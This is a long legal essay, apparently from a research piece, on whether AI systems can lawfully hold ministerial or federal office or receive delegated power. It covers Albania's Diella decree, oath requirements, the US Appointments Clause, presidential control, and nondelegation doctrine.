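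For ministers, it matters more whether the rule sets a qualification or a disqualification. Albania requires every candidate to meet a condition that a program cannot meet. In Britain, the Act of Settlement of 1701 disqualifies people born abroad from offices of trust, though since 1981 this has not applied to Commonwealth or Irish citizens. A program is not born abroad, so the Act's wording does not exclude it.

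By convention, British ministers must sit in one of the houses of Parliament, which only a human being can do, but the law does not require them to. Patrick Gordon Walker became foreign secretary in 1964 despite losing his seat at that year's general election. He served lawfully for three months without a seat in either house, but his position was politically untenable and he resigned when he lost a by-election too.

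The US Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for cabinet secretaries, and Germany's Basic Law sets none for ministers. The Basic Law does require the federal president to be a German voter aged at least forty, but it leaves the choice of ministers to the chancellor, who proposes them, and the president, who appoints them.

Rules for officials below ministerial rank are often stricter. Albanian judges must be citizens who have finished the School of Magistrates and passed a check of their assets and background. Germany's Basic Law provides that the state should, as a rule, entrust the regular exercise of sovereign authority to public servants who owe it "service and loyalty". Those words describe a relationship between a state and a person, although "as a rule" allows exceptions.

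If voters or a government chose an ineligible candidate, the choice might have no legal effect. Tillman (2016) collects American authorities for this view, including an 1866 treatise that calls the election of an ineligible person "absolutely void". Some courts also require the candidate to be eligible on election day, so changing the rule afterwards would be too late. However, under the American "de facto officer" doctrine, courts sometimes uphold what an ineligible official did under an apparently valid title, mainly to protect members of the public who relied on it. It is unknown whether they would do the same for software.

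### Capacity, appointment and acceptance

Eligibility rules rarely mention legal capacity because adult citizens normally have it, but a minister needs it from the first day. In Albania, an act of the Council of Ministers is valid when the prime minister and the minister who proposed it have signed it, and signing is a legal act. Under the European Union's rules on electronic signatures, which apply in Germany, only a natural person can be a signatory, and companies use an electronic seal instead. A program without legal personality can have neither a signature nor a seal in its own name.

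In Albania, the prime minister proposes a minister, the president has seven days to act on the proposal, and parliament then reviews the president's decree within ten days. In 2019, Prime Minister Edi Rama proposed Gent Cakaj as foreign minister, and President Ilir Meta refused to appoint him, arguing that he was unfit. After this dispute, the Constitutional Court held that the three bodies share the power of appointment and that each must assess the candidate, according to Euronews Albania's *Competence to appoint a minister?* (2021).

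The ruling requires the three bodies to make sure that the candidate has the qualities the constitution demands of a minister. It is hard to see what they would assess in a program. Parliament could sensibly ask for test results and the supplier's contract, but it would be auditing a product.

After President Meta refused to appoint Cakaj as foreign minister in 2019, Rama proposed himself for the post and then, according to Euronews Albania, "delegated the office" to Cakaj. As the Albanian news site Exit reported, Meta pointed out that the constitution forbids a minister to exercise any other state function, which seems to rule out a prime minister also serving as foreign minister. Rama took the post anyway, holding the legal responsibility while passing the work to Cakaj. The 2025 Diella decree used a similar arrangement, in which Rama kept the legal responsibility and passed the work to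 a program that could not be a minister.

A candidate must also accept the office. Britain's Promissory Oaths Act 1868 requires ministers to take their oaths as soon as possible after "acceptance of office", and in Germany a minister's official status begins when she receives her letter of appointment or takes the oath, whichever comes first. Acceptance is meaningful because the candidate could have refused. If engineers configure an AI system to output "I accept", the engineers, or whoever instructed them, have made the choice.

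### What the oaths require

All four countries make ministers swear or affirm. The wording differs, and so does the description of who must take the oath.

| Text | Who must take it | Characteristic words | How it excludes non-humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, Article VI | executive and judicial officers, and legislators | "bound by Oath or Affirmation" | by assumption |
| US federal statute | "an individual" elected or appointed to office | "without any mental reservation" | by implication |
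| German Basic Law, Articles 56 and 64 | the chancellor and ministers | "perform my duties conscientiously" | by assumption |
| UK Promissory Oaths Act 1868 | holders of listed offices | "well and truly serve" | by assumption |
| Albanian constitution, Article 99, and ministers' oath | the prime minister, deputy and ministers | "I swear upon my honor" | by assumption |

The American statute comes closest to an express exclusion, though by accident. It applied to "any person" until 1966, when Congress substituted "an individual" as part of a general tidying of the federal employment laws, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2024). The change has since become important because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on that ruling when it refused to let Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, name an AI system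 as the inventor on a patent.

Even so, the statute only requires individuals who take office to swear an oath, and does not expressly limit office to individuals. The definition of "officer" elsewhere in the same title supports such a limit more strongly, because it too refers to an individual. But Congress wrote that definition for the federal employment laws, and it does not settle what the Constitution means by an officer.

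### The argument from the oath

The argument is that the law makes officials swear an oath so that they commit themselves to obeying the law and will suffer if they don't. The Heritage Foundation's essay on the American oath clauses says the aim is to ensure that an officer's first loyalty is to the Constitution. The wording of oaths also refers to an inner state. Someone who swears "without any mental reservation" promises that her private intentions match her words, and Albanian ministers pledge their honour with a hand on the constitution. A system that plays a recording of the same words has no honour to pledge, makes no commitment and has nothing to lose. On this argument, nobody has sworn, so an office that requires an oath remains unfilled.

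The part about conscience is weaker than it looks, because the law doesn't test anyone's conscience. A minister who takes the oath cynically is still validly in office. Britain's Oaths Act 1978 provides that an oath is valid even if the person who took it had no religious belief at the time. If the outward act is enough for a human, it is not obvious why it should not be enough for a machine. A defender of the argument can reply that the law presumes every adult has a conscience, even though it doesn't test for one, and that nobody presumes software has one. That reply is fair, but it depends on what people believe about software, which can change.

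The part about sanctions is stronger, though the sanction rarely comes from the oath itself. Perjury usually concerns false statements of fact, so a minister who breaks a promise to serve well has not committed it. The clearest exception is section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the American Civil War, which bars from office anyone who, as an official, swore to support the Constitution and then joined an insurrection. The constitutional scholars Akhil and Vikram Amar describe it as "providing sanctions for violations of the Article VI Oath Clause", in a passage quoted by the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A lifetime ban from office would not hurt a program as it hurts a politician, because the program's makers could offer a renamed copy the next day.

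### Could a statute replace the oath?

The obvious reply is that an oath is a formality, and legislatures often change formalities. Congress repealed an alternative federal oath in 1884, as the U.S. Code records, and the British Parliament replaced many older oaths in 1868. Albania's constitution sets out the president's oath word for word but only requires ministers to "swear", so an ordinary law could presumably give them a different text.

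The timing of the oath also supports the reply in some countries. A British minister swears after accepting office and loses it only if she declines or neglects to take the oath when asked. A German minister may already be in office when she swears. In both countries, the oath looks more like a duty of the office than a condition of holding it. In Albania it looks more like a condition, because the constitution requires ministers to swear before they take office.

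But a statute can generally change only the wording of the oath, not abolish it. Article VI of the US Constitution requires officers to be "bound", so Congress could not satisfy it with a ceremony that binds nobody. Germany's Basic Law itself requires ministers to take the oath, according to Legislationline, a database of legislation, so removing it would require a constitutional amendment. The United Kingdom is the only one of the four where an ordinary Act could abolish the ministers' oath.

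The reply therefore refutes the claim that machines cannot hold office because they cannot swear an oath. But officials swear oaths because the public needs some hold over the people who govern it, and the reply does not remove that need. A government that dropped the oath for an AI minister would still have to show what replaced it.

### Duties that assume a person

Diella's avatar offered a broader defence in a speech to parliament in September 2025. Periskopi's *Diella talks in the vault* reports the avatar's argument that the constitution is about duty and transparency, not chromosomes, flesh or blood, and that Diella embodied those values as strictly as any colleague. If that is right, the test is whether a program can perform a minister's duties, and it performs some of them better than others.

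**Attending parliament** is probably the easiest requirement for an AI system to meet. The German parliament can require any minister to appear, and Albanian ministers must answer deputies' questions. A system can answer questions at any hour, and a parliament that accepts video links could let it appear on a screen. But deputies question a minister partly to embarrass her into changing course or to build a case for her removal. A program might answer fluently while the people who could change the policy stayed away.

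An AI system could probably declare its assets easily and truthfully, because a program owns nothing, but the declaration would be useless. An American federal officer must also swear, within 30 days of appointment, that neither he nor anyone acting on his behalf paid for help in getting the post. For an AI system, the relevant payments would be those of the company that sold it to the government. That company might have spent heavily on lobbying, but it is doubtful whether it would have been acting on the program's behalf.

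The rules on conflicts of interest fail in a similar way when applied to an AI system. An Albanian minister may not hold another state function or sit on the board of a profit-making company. Suppose a ministry's AI system scores bids for the forty kilometres of road, and Birch used the same commercial model to write its bid. A human minister cannot have separate copies working for both sides. Whether the model has a conflict depends on whether its copies count as one office-holder or several, which the constitution does not specify because its drafters had no need to consider it.

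The rules on resignation and replacement are the hardest to apply to an AI minister. A human minister remains the same person throughout their time in office, but each software update can change how an AI system makes decisions. If the updated version counts as the same minister, the supplier can change how a member of the cabinet decides without anyone's approval. If it counts as a different minister, every update needs a new proposal, decree and parliamentary review. Resignation has little meaning for a system that its operator can switch off. Albania's constitution also requires ministers to stay in office until the next government is appointed, and an operator that withdrew the service would be removing a minister, which only the president can do.

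The rules on ministers' duties do not mention flesh and blood, as the speech correctly said, but they assume a minister who persists over time, has interests separate from her supplier's, and can decide to resign.

### Can a company hold office?

The law has already had to decide which posts one kind of non-human can fill, because companies have been legal persons for centuries.

British company law allows non-human directors within limits. A company may appoint another company as a director, but the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person. In 2015 Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors, with exceptions to be made, but a decade later ministers had still not brought it into force. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director to be a natural person, and Germany has the same rule for the management boards of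 its stock corporations. The British rule shows that a legislature can allow non-human directors while still requiring one human whom regulators can find and disqualify.

Even under British law, which allows a company to be a director of another company, an AI system cannot be a director because it is not a legal person. A company that owned an AI system could become a director and follow the system's output, but the company would be the director, and the board would still need a human member.

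Public-law examples are rarer. An English council must have an external auditor, which can be a firm. Under the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, the auditor can publish a report that the council must consider, and can issue a notice that temporarily stops the council from taking a step the auditor thinks unlawful. Grant Thornton, an accountancy firm that is a separate legal person, issued such a report on Croydon Council's finances in October 2020. The post comes close to a public office, since a statute created it and gave it public powers, and it outlasts any one firm's appointment. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation becomes the receiver of failed national banks, and federal law provides that it "shall accept such appointment". The Corporation is a legal person exercising public power in a position that another kind of receiver might have filled.

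Other statutes expressly exclude non-humans. Britain's Insolvency Act 1986 disqualifies any "person who is not an individual" from acting as an insolvency practitioner, the professional who takes control of a bankrupt company. Parliament therefore knew how to write such an exclusion, and it probably wrote none for ministers because nobody saw a need.

These examples show that public power does not have to belong to a human being. But they do little to show that an AI system could hold it, because a company acts through people. A named partner leads the audit and answers for it, and a board of human directors runs the deposit insurer. Britain's Public Trustee, who administers some people's estates, is a "corporation sole", meaning the law treats the post itself as a legal person. The post can own property, but somebody still has to be appointed to it before it can do anything.

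### Which barriers are textual and which are structural?

A barrier is textual if rewriting the provision would remove it. The requirements of citizenship, age and eligibility for parliament are textual barriers, as are the word "individual" and the wording of the oaths. Some of these provisions are much harder to rewrite than others. Albania would have to amend its constitution to drop the eligibility rule for ministers, whereas Congress could change "individual" back to "person" by ordinary statute.

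Structural barriers would remain after the rewriting, because other rules depend on them. Updates would be easier to deal with than exposure to sanctions. A statute could define the office-holder as one fixed version of a program and require a new appointment for each change, but then nobody could quickly repair a minister's known faults. Sanctions are harder because fines, disqualification and disgrace work on people who want to avoid them. A law could direct them at the supplier or a supervising official instead, but that would again make a human responsible for the office.

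Under current law, Albanian ministers and US presidents must be human, and other US federal officers very probably must be too. In Germany and Britain, the requirement that ministers be human is a long-standing assumption that no legislature has written down. A court would almost certainly enforce it, but it would have to infer the requirement from the office as a whole, because the provisions on who may be a minister contain little direct support for it.

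## Could an AI system be an officer of the United States?

Congress could rewrite the statutes that very probably limit federal office to human beings. The Constitution's Appointments Clause separately controls who may appoint anyone to a post with major federal powers. No American court appears to have ruled on how the Clause applies to an AI system. A dispute would probably concern software that does an officer's work without the title, because an agency that buys a claims system has no reason to call it an official.

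### How officers get their posts

By default, the president nominates an officer and the Senate confirms the choice. Cabinet secretaries and other "principal" officers always need the Senate's consent. Congress may, by statute, let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, an inferior officer is one whose work a principal officer directs and supervises at some level. Junior staff may vet the candidates, but the person with the power to appoint should make the final choice.

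The Appointments Clause stops Congress from filling executive posts itself, and it shows the public whom to blame for a bad appointment. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Election Commission could not exercise most of its powers while Congress chose some of its members.

### The two-part test

The Appointments Clause does not cover most federal workers, because they are employees rather than officers. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), a Justice Department opinion that guides federal agencies, confirms that the Clause applies only to someone with both a continuing position and significant authority. It also specifies that the position must be within the federal government.

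The requirement of a continuing position goes back to *United States v. Germaine* (1879), in which the Court held that a surgeon who examined people claiming pensions was not an officer because his duties were occasional. He worked only when the pensions commissioner sent him a case, and the government paid him by the examination. The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley*. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court applied both conditions to the administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who hear its cases against firms and traders. It held that they were officers because they had permanent posts, took testimony, ruled on evidence and issued decisions.

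The 2025 opinion states the test in terms of "individuals", and a 2007 U.S. Department of Justice opinion refers to "a person who would hold such a position". This wording is weak evidence that only humans can be officers, because both opinions concerned which human jobs are offices and which are ordinary employment, and neither discussed machines. The 2025 opinion also refers to "persons or entities" in discussing government corporations such as the railway company Amtrak.

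### An AI system that rules on benefit claims

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits installs an AI system to decide claims. The system reads each claimant's medical file and work history, decides whether she qualifies, and issues a final ruling. It decides a million claims a year, and it denies one from Dana Ruiz, a warehouse worker with a back injury.

The system's work seems to qualify as continuing. Like the surgeon in *Germaine*, the system acts only when a claim arrives, but claims arrive every day. The Office of Legal Counsel also asks whether a position's duties would continue if someone else took over, whether the position is likely to last, and whether its work is more than incidental to the government's operations. If the agency replaced the system with a rival product, somebody or something would still have to rule on Ruiz's claim, and ruling on claims is the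 agency's purpose.

The agency's best reply is that no position exists, because it bought a product and no statute creates a post of claims adjudicator for the product to fill. The Supreme Court has described an office as a position "established by law", but the Congressional Research Service reports that the Court has not decided whether the lack of such a law defeats a challenge. As of May 2026, litigants were contesting a version of this question over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. In 2012, a federal appeals court thought it would be "anomalous" if the Clause did not reach people with significant authority merely because nobody had formally created their positions. The Justice Department took a similar view of contracts in a 2007 opinion, reasoning that Congress could not avoid the Clause by declining to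 create an office of attorney general and hiring a contractor to run the department.

It is less clear whether the system's authority is significant. *Buckley* helps Ruiz because the powers that the Court reserved for officers included deciding who was eligible for funds. But the funds were for election candidates, and the Commission also wrote rules and sued people. *Lucia* helps her less because the system reads files and doesn't hold hearings or examine witnesses. Still, the Court suggested in *Lucia* that the power to issue decisions that take effect without the agency's approval might be enough by itself. But a federal appeals court has held that the immigration officials who issue certain deportation orders are not officers, even though a deportation order can do more harm than the loss of a benefit.

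The amount of judgement probably matters most. A program that pays a fixed grant to everyone over 67 applies a rule with one correct result, which is hard to call significant authority. Deciding whether Ruiz's back prevents her from working requires weighing doctors' reports that may conflict. If Congress wanted to keep the software outside the Clause, it could replace that judgement with a formula, though the formula would treat some claimants badly.

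### Office or equipment?

Assume that a court finds both conditions met. The agency then has a dilemma.

If the system fills an office, someone has to appoint it. Congress could authorise the head of the department to appoint claims adjudicators, and she could sign a document naming the software. That would follow the Clause's procedure, but the software would not be a valid appointee because it cannot accept the post or take the federal oath. The office would be vacant even though the software was doing the work. Ruiz and other refused claimants could ask a court to set aside their refusals and order new proceedings before a properly appointed official. A court worried about the disruption might let past rulings stand while Congress repaired the scheme, as the Supreme Court did with the election commission's past acts in *Buckley*.

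The agency would therefore prefer to argue that the system is equipment and the rulings belong to an appointed human. Long practice supports part of this. The Office of Legal Counsel explains that employees who merely assist an officer or act as the officer's agents need no appointment under the Clause, provided the law gives the power to the officer and not to them. In 1925 the Supreme Court held that deputy US marshals were not officers, even though they could use force. Gelblum, in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, argues more broadly that subordinates who receive power from an officer by internal order hold no constitutional office as long as they act as "mere agents" of that officer. On this reasoning, software that sorts medical files can presumably be treated as an extension of the agency head, since even an armed deputy can be treated as an extension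 of the marshal.

*Lucia* limits this argument. The Securities and Exchange Commission could review its judges' decisions, and a decision became the Commission's own if it declined review, but the Court still held that the judges were officers. An agency therefore cannot treat an adjudicator as equipment just because the agency's head can review the adjudicator's decisions but rarely does.

A statute created the judges' posts and specified their duties, whereas the deputy marshals used power that belonged to the marshal. The agency's position is therefore much stronger if the statute provides that the agency head decides disability claims and may use software to do so than if it provides that "the system shall determine" who qualifies. The same program could issue the same refusal to Ruiz under either text, but under the first there is a named person whom Ruiz can sue and Congress can summon.

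The Appointments Clause covers only positions within the federal government. If an outside contractor ran the system for the agency, the contractor's use of federal power would fall under the private nondelegation doctrine instead.

### Reviewing a million rulings

*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) is the main authority on what the responsible human must be able to do. It concerned administrative patent judges, who could cancel a patent and whose decisions no superior in the executive branch could review. The Court held that their power to issue final decisions was incompatible with their appointment by the secretary of commerce as inferior officers. It kept their posts but held unenforceable the part of the statute that stopped the director of the patent office from reviewing their decisions.

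The Court explained that the director "need not review every decision" but must have the discretion to review any of them. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court applied the same idea to a panel whose recommendations decide which preventive treatments health insurers must cover. The health secretary had enough control because he could remove the members at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. He did not need the power to order the panel to make a recommendation.

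Ruiz's agency would therefore not need a human to read each ruling. Suppose one appointed official reviews rulings full-time, for 2,000 hours a year, and spends ten minutes on each. She can read 12,000, or 1.2% of the million. If the system gets 3% of claims wrong, a random sample of that size would contain about 360 errors, and about 29,640 others would stand. *Arthrex* does not make that unlawful, because the test is whether she could have reviewed any particular ruling.

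But discretion to review rulings means little if the official cannot tell which ones need review. Patent disputes are few and expensive, and the losing company has lawyers who will point out a mistake, whereas a disability claimant who is refused benefits may not know that one was made. For the official's discretion to matter, claimants would need a way to ask her for review, the system would have to keep a record she can follow, and she would need the legal power to substitute her own ruling. *Braidwood* also suggests a waiting period, so that she can stop a ruling before Ruiz goes without money. The Court has not said that the Constitution requires any of these, and it has not considered what happens when an official has the legal power to review rulings but there are too many for her to review.

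Software makes one kind of supervision easier. An official who finds that the system misreads back injuries can have it corrected for every later claim, while a chief judge cannot do the same with a hundred human judges. This gives the official good control over the system, but it doesn't help a claimant whose refusal is already final.

*Arthrex* also does not remove the need for an appointment. Everyone agreed that a department head had appointed the patent judges. They disputed whether the judges' powers were too great for that form of appointment. Review by a superior can make an appointed judge an inferior officer, but it does not follow that review can substitute for an appointee.

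### Removal and presidential control

The president controls officers by firing them as well as by appointing them. For ninety years, the case *Humphrey's Executor* had allowed Congress to protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal without good cause. The Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, because her service did not fit his priorities, and the Court held that he was entitled to. It reasoned that officers like her "exercise the President's power, not their own", so he must be able to remove them at will. The majority also treated the Commission's in-house rulings as executive power.

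The decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has limits. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the *Cook* ruling as narrow and says it faulted the administration for not letting a governor argue her case before she was fired. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) adds that *Slaughter* did not settle the position of inferior officers and may also affect administrative law judges and civil servants, the people an AI claims system would replace.

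An AI system fits the reasoning in *Slaughter* only in part. The government can switch it off or replace it at any time, but the Court values removal partly because the prospect of it makes subordinates obey, and that prospect does not influence software. The president would instead control the system by changing its instructions or firing the human in charge of it.

This makes it harder to protect such a system from politics. Suppose Congress, worried that presidents would adjust the claims system to save money, forbade any change to it for seven years without proof of a defect. Federal Trade Commissioners also had seven-year terms and could be removed only for cause. If the system exercises executive power, a court could treat the ban on changes as equivalent to that limit on removal. Congress would be safer if it prescribed a procedure, such as testing and publishing each change before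 it takes effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies.

### The "unitary artificial executive"

*Slaughter* gives the president legal control over the people at the top of agencies, but no president has time to supervise the nearly three million employees below them. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture delivered eight months before the ruling, argues that AI could remove this limit. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. Four extend what a president can do, for example by making it possible to detect and punish every violation of a law. The fifth concerns control over the executive branch itself.

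The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict what he would want. Agencies would then run their memos, agendas and recommendations through the model to check that they match his priorities. A president can usually attend to 20 or 30 major issues, but the model would produce a presidential "opinion" on organic food labels or a wetlands permit he had never heard of. From time to time, staff would show him a sample of the model's answers and correct it. Rozenshtein calls the result a "cognitive proxy" for the president.

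The legal argument relies on the Supreme Court's reasoning. The Court has stressed that the president and vice president are the only officials elected by the whole nation, and has concluded that the president must oversee how the laws are carried out. If so, a tool that aligns millions of decisions with his wishes would seem to make government more democratic. Rozenshtein rejects this reasoning and offers the scenario as a warning to those who accept it. He argues that the friction of a bureaucracy, with its independent professionals and dissenting experts, may be part of what protects the country from tyranny. *Slaughter* has since strengthened the premise he attacked.

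Rozenshtein holds that all five mechanisms fit comfortably within current doctrine. For the proxy, a model of the president's views, that depends on whether officials may overrule it. The members of the panel in *Braidwood* were mere employees while their recommendations were only advice. They became officers who needed a valid appointment when Congress made some of the recommendations binding on insurers in 2010. The proxy's output is likewise only advice if officials may ignore it. But if no ruling can go out without the proxy's approval, it has a veto, and a litigant could object that nobody appointed it. The White House would answer that the veto is the president's own and that he needs no appointment under the Appointments Clause. That answer is plausible when he has set the policy, but much less so when the model has predicted his view on a matter he never considered.

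Jack Goldsmith, another scholar of presidential power, raised practical doubts in December 2025. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Rozenshtein discuss a second American strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith asked how a model could have predicted that, and Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith added that officials learn from arguing with each other and from facts the president does not know, and he doubted that the government could competently build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that the model only needs to follow the president better than human subordinates do, and that even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal.

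That reply is convincing for routine decisions, where subordinates often have little idea what the president wants. It does not address the loss of deliberation, because even if a model predicted the president's first reaction perfectly, he could still miss advice that would have changed his mind. There is also little evidence that anyone has tried this. The lecture presents DOGE's use of an AI model to sort employees' replies to a mass email as a real example, but in the conversation Rozenshtein said he did not know how far that effort had got.

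Another objection is that AI systems might obey unlawful orders. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars, notes that human officials sometimes refuse or report such orders, partly because a later government could prosecute them. AI systems would have no such reason to refuse unless the law required their designers to build one in. The agenda lists dozens of open questions about AI in the executive branch, but none concerns the Appointments Clause. Scholars have so far written more about how presidents could use AI than about who would have to appoint it.

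The proxy would be easiest to install for benefit claims, but also hardest to justify there. Rozenshtein gives the example of a model that scores every asylum application, which one president could tune to refuse nearly everyone and the next could tune to admit them. Bremer and Eskridge (2026) argue in *The Unitary Executive and the Due Process State* that a president, who must faithfully execute statutes, needs impartial officers to decide individual claims, and that presidential control has to coexist with that impartiality. On this view, the president may set the agency's policy for judging back injuries, as far as the statute allows, but he may not have the system refuse Ruiz because it predicts that he would like fewer people to qualify.

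## Can a legislature or an official delegate power to an AI system?

Instead of appointing an AI system to an office, a government can leave the power with a human office-holder and let the system use it. The law of delegation determines whether this is lawful. American law has separate rules for Congress giving power to an agency, officials passing their power on, and private companies ending up with it. British and Australian courts start with a stricter rule but relax it for ministers. Judges developed all these rules for people and organisations, and no court in the three countries seems to have decided whether an official can delegate to software.

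### From Congress to an agency

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine stops Congress from transferring it to others. Congress may still let an agency work out the details of a law if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts check whether Congress made clear the general policy the agency must follow and the limits of its authority. They expect more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for decisions on narrow technical points.

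The test is easy to pass. According to a Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. The case discussed in the comment concerns the fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund, and the statute doesn't cap their payments but only directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount.

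In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this delegation by six votes to three. The majority read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, and noted that the statute also specifies whom the programmes serve and what kinds of service they can cover. The challengers wanted a numerical limit, but the Court observed that, on their view, Congress could satisfy the Constitution by letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, which would restrain nobody. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the Court has since declined a refrigerants company's petition that would have let it change or replace the test.

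Suppose Congress let the disability agency use automated systems to decide whether a medical condition prevents a claimant such as Dana Ruiz from working. The test concerns how much guidance Congress gave, whatever the agency uses to follow it, and that standard would guide a program as much as it guides a clerk. A statute that gave the power to the program itself would be harder to defend. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a concurring opinion in *Consumers' Research* that officials who implement a statute exercise executive power under a president who supervises and directs them. A program outside any agency would not fit that description, but some agency would have to run it, and a court would probably treat that agency as the real recipient of the power.

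### From an official to a subordinate or an outsider

Statutes usually give power to "the Secretary" or "the Commission", who cannot do all the work personally. The leading case on what they may delegate is the D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) credits the opinion with bringing order to earlier cases he had found confusing.

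A 1996 statute required the FCC to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to lease to new competitors, taking into account whether the competitors would be "impaired" without them. The FCC found that conditions varied too much for a single national answer and let state commissions decide market by market. The statute neither allowed nor forbade this delegation, and the FCC argued that it was therefore permitted.

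The court disagreed. Officials may subdelegate to their own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but to outsiders only if there is positive evidence that Congress allowed it. An agency plainly remains responsible for its subordinates' decisions, but when an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to blame, and the outsider may pursue goals of its own.

An AI system is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body, so the court's reasons are more useful here than its categories. If the disability agency runs the system, writes its instructions and answers for its rulings, responsibility is as clear as it is with a junior employee. If an outside company can change how the system decides, the agency's policy can drift as it might with a state commission, and the agency may take longer to notice than it would with a commission.

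The agency's better argument is that it hasn't subdelegated anything. The D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency may have outsiders collect facts or give advice as long as the agency makes the final decision. An agency may also make its approval depend on a related decision by someone else. For example, the managers of a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. On this reasoning, a system that extracts dates from Ruiz's medical file or recommends a ruling has received no power.

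But the court added that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice. A vague right of final review does not make such an arrangement lawful either. Parties unhappy with a state commission's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC had not promised to answer by any date, or at all. An agency's process would have a similar weakness if its system refused Ruiz and the agency offered her only a complaints form with no deadline for a reply.

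### From the government to a private company

The private nondelegation doctrine began with a challenge to a 1935 statute that let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on wages and hours that would bind the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests could be adverse to those of the competitors they were regulating. Congress responded with a law under which boards of coal producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal agency could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the agency's authority.

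*Consumers' Research* extended this to a private non-profit company that estimates the cost of the telecommunications fund. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy and must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the company's estimates automatically. The Court replied that the agency's approval is enough, "regardless of how freely given", as long as the recommendations cannot take effect without it. It reasoned that a low rejection rate proves little, because the company and the FCC may settle their differences informally beforehand, or the task may leave little to disagree about.

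This is consistent with the D.C. Circuit's warning about rubber-stamping, because the Supreme Court was deciding whether the arrangement violated the Constitution, while the D.C. Circuit was deciding whether the FCC had obeyed the statute that gave it the power. An agency whose official approves every AI output without reading it might therefore comply with the Constitution but violate the statute that gave it the power.

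Whether a company is private is not always clear. Congress created the passenger railway Amtrak as a corporation, and a 2008 law gave it a joint role with a federal regulator in writing performance standards that affected the freight railways whose tracks it uses. An appeals court held in 2013 that this was a delegation to a private party. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose because the political branches had created it, controlled its board, defined its mission and supervised its budget (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). The freight railways then won on the ground that even a public body should not regulate its rivals if it has commercial interests. The appeals court resolved the problem in 2018 by removing an arbitration clause that could have imposed Amtrak's preferred standards on the regulator.

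No commercial AI developer resembles Amtrak in these respects. The government did not found Google, for example, and does not appoint its board. Such a company would hold any delegated power as a private party.

The company can reply that it sold a tool and decides nobody's claim. It can cite a 2004 case in which an appeals court let the FCC use a private firm's measurements of local radio markets when applying limits on station ownership. The court allowed this because the FCC alone still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. But a language model's developer does more than supply measurements. It chooses the training data and shapes which answers the model tends to give and which requests it refuses, and an update can change the results for thousands of claimants. An article on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, discusses SweetREX,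 a federal tool for finding regulations to repeal. SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini model, so the government is unlikely to understand fully how the model was trained.

The answer should probably depend on who controls changes to the model. If the agency fixes one version, tests it and approves each update, the developer is an ordinary supplier. But if the developer updates the model without notice and its outputs bind people without an official's approval, the developer influences decisions in a way nobody in government has accepted. The agency would then have difficulty showing the "authority and surveillance" that *Sunshine Anthracite* requires.

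The concern about adverse interests in *Carter Coal* could also matter here. The US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. Nothing suggests that Gemini is biased towards Waymo, but a rival carmaker would have an obvious ground for challenging the rules.

Appeals courts disagree about how early the government has to be involved. A federal statute lets a private horseracing authority investigate and fine people in the sport, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission. The Fifth Circuit held in June 2026 that "tail-end" review was not enough, partly because penalties take effect at once unless someone suspends them. The Sixth Circuit had accepted the scheme because the Commission could review sanctions and write rules that tightened its control.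 The Congressional Research Service reported in September that petitions to the Supreme Court were pending. If the Fifth Circuit is right, a contractor's AI system could not safely cut off Ruiz's benefits and leave the agency to check the decision on appeal.

### The case for machine rulemaking

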